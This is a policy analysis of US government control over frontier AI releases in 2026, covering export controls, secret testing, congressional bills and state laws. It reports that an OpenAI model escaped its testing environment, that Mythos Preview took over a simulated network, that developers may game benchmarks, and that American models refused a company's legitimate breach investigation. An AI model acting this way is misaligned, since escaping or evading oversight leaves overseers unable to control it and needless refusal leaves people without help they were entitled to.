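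A developer that disagrees with a designation has few ways to challenge it. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that Section 5(c) of the June order creates no right enforceable in court. The order also does not limit the NSA director to models whose developers have asked for a decision, so a company that does not take part could still have its model designated.

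Critics of calling this a licensing system can point out that no statute establishes one. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argued in early June that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system that lacked a plausible legal basis. Four days later, Commerce found an at least arguable basis for controls in export law. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and the controls ended before any court ruled on them.

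### Pressure through government contracts

Tillipman, who writes about government procurement, expected federal contracts to compel companies to participate, although the June order itself disclaims compulsion. An agency could require bidders to participate, or it could score participants more highly. Tillipman thought scoring would often work faster, because companies change their behavior before anyone announces a requirement.

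Her best precedent is FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud computing. It began as guidance from the White House budget office and soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies. Congress later put it into law. Such requirements can also affect developers that have no government contracts, because a contractor that builds a product on someone else's model may have to demand the same commitments from the model's developer.

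A national security directive signed on June 5 tells agencies, according to Chatham House, to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The directive concerned usage restrictions like Anthropic's, not model testing, but it showed that officials were willing to use contracts to change developers' policies.

Tillipman made this prediction in June, before the testing framework existed. Because the framework remains secret, it is hard to tell whether agencies have since begun to reward participation.

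### The administration's case

The White House says it is cooperating with companies against a real threat. During the Anthropic shutdown, spokesman Kush Desai said the administration was working with industry to balance innovation with security concerns "that affect both the United States and our allies", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

The America First Policy Institute added that the June order followed the industry's own practice. OpenAI already ran a program that gave vetted security professionals its models before wide release, and Anthropic had Project Glasswing. In the institute's view, the order standardizes such programs and lets officials learn early what a model can do. History supports the claim about industry practice. The Royal United Services Institute's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* traces staged release back to 2019, when OpenAI published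 GPT-2 in steps so that people could study the risks.

The threat is also better supported by evidence than most claims in this debate, since the UK's AI Security Institute had watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network. Even some of the administration's critics accept that it may need to act. The Center for American Progress wrote that the action against Anthropic's models "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that a benchmark for dangerous abilities is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order provided.

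But this evidence supports having a way to delay a dangerous model more than it supports how officials used their power in June. They published no evidence then that Fable 5's weakness gave attackers anything new.

In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Will Rinehart (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the change went beyond one dispute. Developers used to train, test and release models freely, he wrote, but Mythos had changed the terms of the debate. He saw an "ad hoc licensing regime" replacing that freedom. Companies could formally release what they liked, but in practice they had to satisfy secret standards, and a model counted as secure "when the government says so".

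The GPT-5.6 preview is good evidence for that last remark, because OpenAI's own safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. Rinehart's claim that Commerce had ended "an era" is less convincing, since both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were open to the public by the time his article appeared on July 15. He also quoted an acquaintance in national security as saying that "no one cared about AI until Mythos". That is true of many senior officials, but CAISI had been testing unreleased models for well over a year.

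### Secrecy and favoritism

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, objected mainly to how arbitrary the policy was. He told Axios that the government had shown it was willing to "arbitrarily and abruptly" remove America's best models from foreign use. In an interview described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he called the worldwide export controls, imposed with "about 90 minutes' notice", the most glaring departure from the spirit of the 2025 action plan. OpenAI, his new employer, has an obvious interest in lighter controls, but Ball does not oppose all oversight. He called for compulsory audits in the spring.

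The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the complaint about secrecy more pointedly on June 26. It argued that nobody, not even the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval, and that officials seemed to have no settled idea of what would make them comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos. That was hard to dispute in June, when officials had not yet written the framework. The finished version reportedly still left key terms undefined.

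A Semafor columnist gave a more charitable explanation in August. He agreed that secret tests inspire little confidence and that nobody would accept them for drugs or cars. But he thought the government had no finished method to hide, and compared AI to the airplanes of the 1920s. If he was right, publishing the framework would have done little harm and might have brought useful criticism.

A better argument for keeping the test questions secret is that developers would otherwise train their models to pass. Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, raised the same worry about companies gaming benchmarks. Tillipman accepted this argument but objected to keeping the standard itself secret. Developers can know what standard their models must meet without seeing the test questions.

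Critics worry about favoritism as much as secrecy. Conner imagined the White House giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, or blocking one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the President's family had invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that any administration that controls a company's access to revenue could extract concessions, perhaps even over what its models may output. The institute preferred CAISI's voluntary tests.

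No one has shown that either of Conner's examples has happened. Most of the evidence that officials would use such power against a company they dislike comes from Anthropic's case, where a judge found that the government-wide ban was illegal retaliation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the June shutdown also had more to do with the government's feud with Anthropic than with the model.

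The treatment of OpenAI two weeks later counts against this. Officials were gentler with OpenAI, which received a request, than with Anthropic, which had faced criminal penalties. But Anthropic had already launched its model and OpenAI had not, so the two cases differ too much for a fair comparison. A court or congressional committee would need the government's internal records to settle the matter.

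Just Security identified a less obvious form of favoritism, toward the largest developers. The June order directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", mentioned no one else, and did not define "trusted partner". Companies with good access to the White House may benefit from that arrangement. Within a day of the signing, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of trusted-partner status. Smaller developers reportedly did not know whether they could volunteer a model for review, which is consistent with this account.

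### Those who want rules

Much of the industry wanted the government involved, but on clearer terms. In June, Anthropic proposed giving the government standing power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no laboratory should make such decisions alone. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that after the GPT-5.6 request, some people in the industry even missed Biden-style regulation.

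Investors mostly disliked the uncertainty. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, called the government's involvement "super important" as long as it balanced safety with broad access. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the access limits "hugely bearish" because investors might value developers less if officials could delay their best products.

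David Sacks distrusts such requests for rules and has accused unnamed companies of "seeking regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms that helped write them. His suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can afford lawyers and safety tests that small ones cannot. But private negotiations with officials also favor large developers, and outsiders can at least read and challenge a published rule.

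Several designs are workable. The European Union's AI Act gives its AI Office published powers to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them with help from independent experts. RUSI contrasted this with a secret American threshold. Tillipman would have CAISI publish the standards and accredit outside testers, while the NSA supplied the classified details separately. Conner would give the President a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argued that any system for licensing model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

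Anthropic and Conner disagree sharply about how much to trust the administration, but both would let it stop a dangerous release under a written law. The events of June support that position better than any other. A government can reasonably delay a model that can attack weakly defended networks by itself, but without a published standard and a way to contest the delay, nobody can tell whether the decision was sound, mistaken or vindictive.

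### Kimi K3 and the race with China

Sacks would object that even a well-written approval law would slow the United States down. On July 16, China's Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of coding website interfaces. The next day, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and a push for officials to approve models in advance. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. He favored "permissionless innovation", which he credited with winning the internet for America, and would address particular risks "in a targeted way".

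Others were equally alarmed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the country's commanding lead was gone.

American restrictions can hardly explain how good Kimi K3 was. Moonshot released it 34 days after the export controls on Anthropic began, and developers spend months building such a model. Chinese developers were already close. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In the spring, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind. Sacks could fairly reply that a small lead makes every delay matter more.

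Coding contests are also a poor guide to hacking ability, which is the main reason for the restrictions. In June, Axios reported on two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones. But a week after Kimi K3's release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind. On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 in April, so on this measure Moonshot had roughly reached the level Anthropic was at just before Mythos Preview.

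The joint assessment only partly answers Sacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The institute also warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Holding back an American model therefore gives defenders some months, and the number seems to be falling.

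The race also complicates Sacks's remedy. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. If the accusation is correct, every powerful American model sold to the public also gives Chinese developers something to copy.

*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, predicted in June that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. The predicted slowdown had not happened by December. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new flagship models in the autumn, and in November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked models from those three companies in the top three places. The known restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had each lasted less than three weeks. The testing framework may still have delayed some of the autumn models, but neither the companies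 nor the government publishes that information.

The effect on foreign sales is less clear. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were gaining users overseas by late July. Price explains much of this. Augusto Marietti, head of the software company Kong, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that businesses were turning to open models because the flagship ones were "too expensive", and Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Axios also listed regulatory uncertainty among the reasons for the shift, but the surge had begun before June 12, so the restrictions were probably a minor cause.

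### The cost abroad

The June shutdown undercut President Trump's own export program. In July 2025 he ordered officials to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software to friendly countries. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* quotes a tech industry source who said foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could switch it off. Ball went further and said the strategy behind the program was "no longer relevant" to decision makers.

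Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy thought the action might be "a one-off". He was partly right, because no second worldwide export order had become public by early December, but officials did limit GPT-5.6 within two weeks, by request. Commerce still says it can reimpose the first order, and a cautious foreign buyer would have to take that into account.

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, predicted lasting damage to trust. Cameron Kerry, now at the Brookings Institution, was acting commerce secretary in 2013 when Edward Snowden leaked files about American surveillance. He recalled that foreign customers then looked for alternatives to American technology, and that the distrust continued for years, during which the EU's top court twice struck down agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry thought the shutdown,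 like the handling of the leaks, treated allies as adversaries.

Foreign leaders' first reactions supported him. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". The cutoff strengthened the case for national alternatives, but efforts to build them were already under way. Kerry himself counted 46 countries putting public money into about 135 projects, and the EU had launched its plan for technological independence in early June, before the cutoff.

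Switching away from American AI would also be difficult. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models would make an attractive backup for some uses, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centers or chips to make the administration reconsider. So a government may keep buying American models while paying for a second source, and this shift would take years to show up in sales.

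Allies were more immediately worried about defending their own networks. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. Foreign diplomats had already complained to Kerry that Project Glasswing began with only American participants. When American companies repair Windows or Linux, users everywhere benefit, but neither they nor the US government will scan the software that a Danish hospital or a Spanish bank wrote for itself. RUSI expected repeated exclusion to push countries, especially poorer ones, toward open models, many of them Chinese.

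At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for sharing the most capable models. Chatham House feared that this would widen the gap between countries with access and those without. It also warned that restrictions on foreigners would shut out allied safety institutes and weaken the shared evidence about what the models can do. Britain's AI Security Institute, at least, was not shut out for long. In July it was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also examined Kimi K3 with CAISI.

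## What became of the framework's proposals in Congress and the states?

As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the national AI standard the White House requested in March. It had neither preempted state AI laws nor set rules for frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted on November 29 that the year's main attempts to override state AI laws had been an executive order, the March framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute". Meanwhile, New York and Illinois prepared to enforce their own frontier-model laws, alongside California's.

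### Rival bills in March

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on March 18, two days before the White House released its framework. Her draft was 291 pages long, and the framework was four. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026), written for the law firm Holland & Knight, compares the two. Both would restrain the states, but Blackburn would also require companies to report AI's effects on jobs and give chatbot developers a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. The White House wanted security agencies to understand frontier models, while Blackburn proposed a formal program to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. Her draft shows that at least one prominent Republican wanted binding rules before the public had heard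 of Mythos.

Democrats objected mainly to preemption. On March 20, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia and four colleagues introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws and block a moratorium on such laws. Senator Mark Warner was milder, saying in his office's *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework* (2026) that the framework took "some steps in the right direction" but lacked substance.

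The administration needed some of these Democrats, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate. It could not count on every Republican either. In the summer of 2025, senators had voted 99 to 1 to remove a preemption provision from the budget bill, and lawmakers left similar language out of the defense policy bill that December, as Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported.

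### Federal vetting in exchange for preemption

Mythos seemed to offer a way out of this deadlock. On May 7, while officials were discussing whether to vet new models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* that an executive order on vetting could help the administration win votes for its framework. An AI industry source said Democrats had become more interested in negotiating since news of the vetting plans broke. Democrats often complained that preemption would remove state safeguards without replacing them with federal ones, and compulsory vetting would have partly addressed that complaint.

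But the June order made the review voluntary, so it gave Democrats little to trade for. Two days later, on June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious offer, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them.

The draft combined binding federal duties with a temporary preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a plan for assessing "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have to cover the security of model weights and the risks of using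 a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades oversight. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft also called for a form of outside audit and for protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used the models. Trahan's office said the draft would displace one California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. It also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish "federalizing"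 a law from preempting it.

Another provision would extend through fiscal 2035 a 2015 law that lets companies share information on cyber threats without antitrust liability. The extension would have helped the software-flaw clearinghouse that Trump had just ordered. Objections to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had helped hold up a long-term renewal.

### Why the bargain failed

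House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft on the day it came out. Its leaders, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The labor federation AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the bill's preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the bill would turn the current floor for AI rules, which states can add to, into a ceiling that they can't go beyond.

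Republicans didn't unite behind the draft either. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for a bill. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Some politicians wanted a far larger federal role. Senator Bernie Sanders said in June he would propose a public fund holding half of each major AI company, with enough votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. Trump told reporters he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes. He talked about sharing the profits with the public, which Sanders wanted in addition to control.

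In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would preempt so many state laws. This criticism is more useful than outright rejection because it identifies what the sponsors would have to change. Bullock also described a "remarkable shift" in the AI debate since the Mythos announcement in April.

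People in Washington had long expected the draft, and Mythos was not the only reason for it. Trahan faced criticism over preemption even before she released it. Alarm over Mythos probably made federal safety duties easier to defend, and a few Democrats accepted preemption in exchange for them. But there is no sign that federal vetting won over as many Democrats as the administration needed.

The coming election also made a deal less likely. Trahan said on June 9 that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Lieu, however, was preparing a separate plan for "when Democrats are in control next year". Democrats who expected to win the House in November had little reason to accept a bill in June that overrode state laws, since they could write their own bill in January.

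### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues tried again on July 23 with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which developed the frontier-model part of the June draft. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size, including model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports.

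The largest developers would also face continuing assessments by licensed private organizations, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The models themselves would not need a license. The bill would create a public register of large developers and their ultimate owners. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the bill counts spending on AI development as well as revenue. A company that spends billions on models but sells almost nothing could therefore face the heavier duties.

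The bill's strongest provision would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Secretary Lutnick had relied on a disputed reading of export law to get Anthropic's models off the market. The provision would give his department explicit power to act, but in a much narrower set of emergencies. If "catastrophic" meant what it did in the June draft, the known weakness in Fable 5 would be unlikely to qualify.

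The sponsors narrowed their proposal to preempt state law. The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development in general. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws and their rules for minors, government purchasing, and the businesses and people who use AI. The word "new" might spare laws already in force, but Trahan said the bill would give developers "a single, clear national standard", which suggests that the sponsors wanted to replace those laws.

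The table shows how the proposed exchange changed between March and November.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal duties for frontier developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March framework | "Unduly burdensome" AI laws and any regulation of AI development | None | Request to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 4 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Risk plans, audits, incident reports | Discussion draft |
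| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | New developer duties in three areas | Similar duties in tiers, plus emergency orders | In House committees when introduced |
| Trahan's proposal, November 19 | Only laws less protective than the federal bill | As in the FRONTIER Act | Proposed revision |

The sponsors differed in tone about how much the bill would achieve. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called AI risk "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that it would cover just a handful of companies. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited that week's news that an OpenAI model had escaped the company's testing environment. The incident gave the sponsors a timely argument, but they had been working on these provisions since at least June.

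House leaders sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Saxena (2026) reported on September 17, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

The White House's request to protect household electricity bills, one of the framework's less disputed ideas, did better. On September 16, the House passed a similar bill that would make state utility regulators consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. A state could still decide against the charge.

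### Congress questions the summer's interventions

Members of Congress also responded directly to the executive branch. In May, 32 House members signed a letter on cybersecurity, and in June a bipartisan group of four asked Lutnick to justify the export controls on Anthropic.

The most detailed letter came on August 3 from five Democratic senators: Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. They wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. The senators accepted that the government may have had real security concerns and that it "cannot be passive" about models that break into networks, but they complained that officials had acted in an "ad hoc and unpredictable" way (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026).

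The senators asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. Several concerned the gaps that critics of de facto licensing had identified: what standards officials applied, which agency decided, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. The senators also asked how officials would tell an isolated bypass of a model's safeguards from a danger that justified restrictions. Another question concerned changes to a model that officials had requested informally, with an export control as the implied alternative. Such requests would be hard for outsiders to detect, since a company might prefer to comply quietly.

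The senators argued that unpredictable access would drive customers toward Chinese models. They noted that the stock price of a Chinese laboratory under US trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the June 12 shutdown, but this is weak evidence because share prices rise for many reasons. They also cited the company that OpenAI's models broke into, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help. This is stronger evidence and shows a real drawback of strict safeguards, although developers had chosen those safeguards and only some of the pressure for them came from Washington.

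As a remedy, they urged the administration to work with Congress on a law, writing that a rigorous and predictable way of evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework". This put them closer to Anthropic's position than to the framework's. They did not endorse a particular bill or mention preemption.

On September 29, the day six companies signed the Accord, one senator blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews by objecting to a request for unanimous consent. The Senate can pass bills quickly this way, but only if no senator objects. The bill's failure shows that the summer's incidents had not produced a consensus, but not how many senators would have voted for it.

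### A Democratic Congress in January

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, with control starting in January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. The article suggests the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

The election has already changed the deal. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of the FRONTIER Act that includes "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal bill would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. This would meet much of Carson's objection from June, but it would deny the White House most of what it wanted from preemption, since a company could still face different and stricter rules in several states. Republicans who joined the bill to get one national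 standard may not accept the change, and Trump could veto a bill that included it.

A floor can also be hard to apply, because it isn't always obvious which law is more protective. One state might require faster incident reports but exempt more companies, while another might cover every company but allow more time to report.

### The states go ahead

States had not waited for Congress. By mid-June, six months after Trump warned them not to regulate AI, they were "increasingly doing just that", according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

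Three states have passed laws aimed at the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' November article *New York RAISE Act*. New York has already opened registration for covered companies.

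Illinois passed the most demanding requirement. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have independent audits every year. In its July note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits. The companies that signed the Accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, which gives them about a year to prepare for the Illinois requirement. Companies can't choose to stop the Illinois audits, as they could with those promised under the Accord.

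The state laws are less demanding than the White House's talk of burdens might suggest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills with voluntary industry practice and foreign rules through June 2026, and found that the most demanding bills had failed, while those that became law mostly matched what leading companies already did. This weakens the argument that the laws are holding developers back, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about inconsistency, because even modest laws can set different deadlines for the same report.

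Incident reporting is a good example. The table compares what a developer would have to tell the government, and how soon.

| Arrangement | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 15 days | Draft only |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Not enacted |
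| June order | None | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's promises of June 30 | "Quickly", for serious bypasses of safeguards | Promise to the government |
| The Accord | None; reports go to the company's own directors | Voluntary |

In June, the federal bill's sponsors used California's reporting deadline, but in July they switched to New York's, which is 12 days shorter. After a cyberattack, the victim and other companies with the same weakness could use those 12 days to defend themselves. However, a faster report may be less reliable, and neither deadline helps if a developer doesn't know what its model has done.

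The federal arrangements in operation are the weakest of these. They set no fixed deadline and have no stated penalty for failing to report. The testing framework might contain a reporting rule, but its text is still secret.

### Taking the states to court

The administration could not get a statute, so it also turned to litigation. On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced the AI Litigation Task Force that Trump had ordered in December. Crossan and colleagues noted that the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws, due by March 11, had not appeared by late March.

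The main target was Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over the law, but Colorado replaced it before any court ruled. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, which relies mainly on notice requirements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements.

The administration could fairly count this as a success, since the rules it disliked were gone. But the suits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's legislators had amended the law before. Without a ruling, other states still didn't know whether the Justice Department's arguments would hold up in court.

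The Federal Trade Commission tried a different legal theory on July 1, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law". EPIC has the stronger argument, because a policy statement can't displace a state law by itself. But a judge could still find that a state law conflicts with the federal consumer protection law the commission enforces.

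Neither approach had led to a court ruling on preemption by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Colorado dispute would also be an imperfect precedent for the frontier laws. It concerned discrimination by automated systems, while the California, New York and Illinois laws mostly require developers to disclose, report and check their own safety work.
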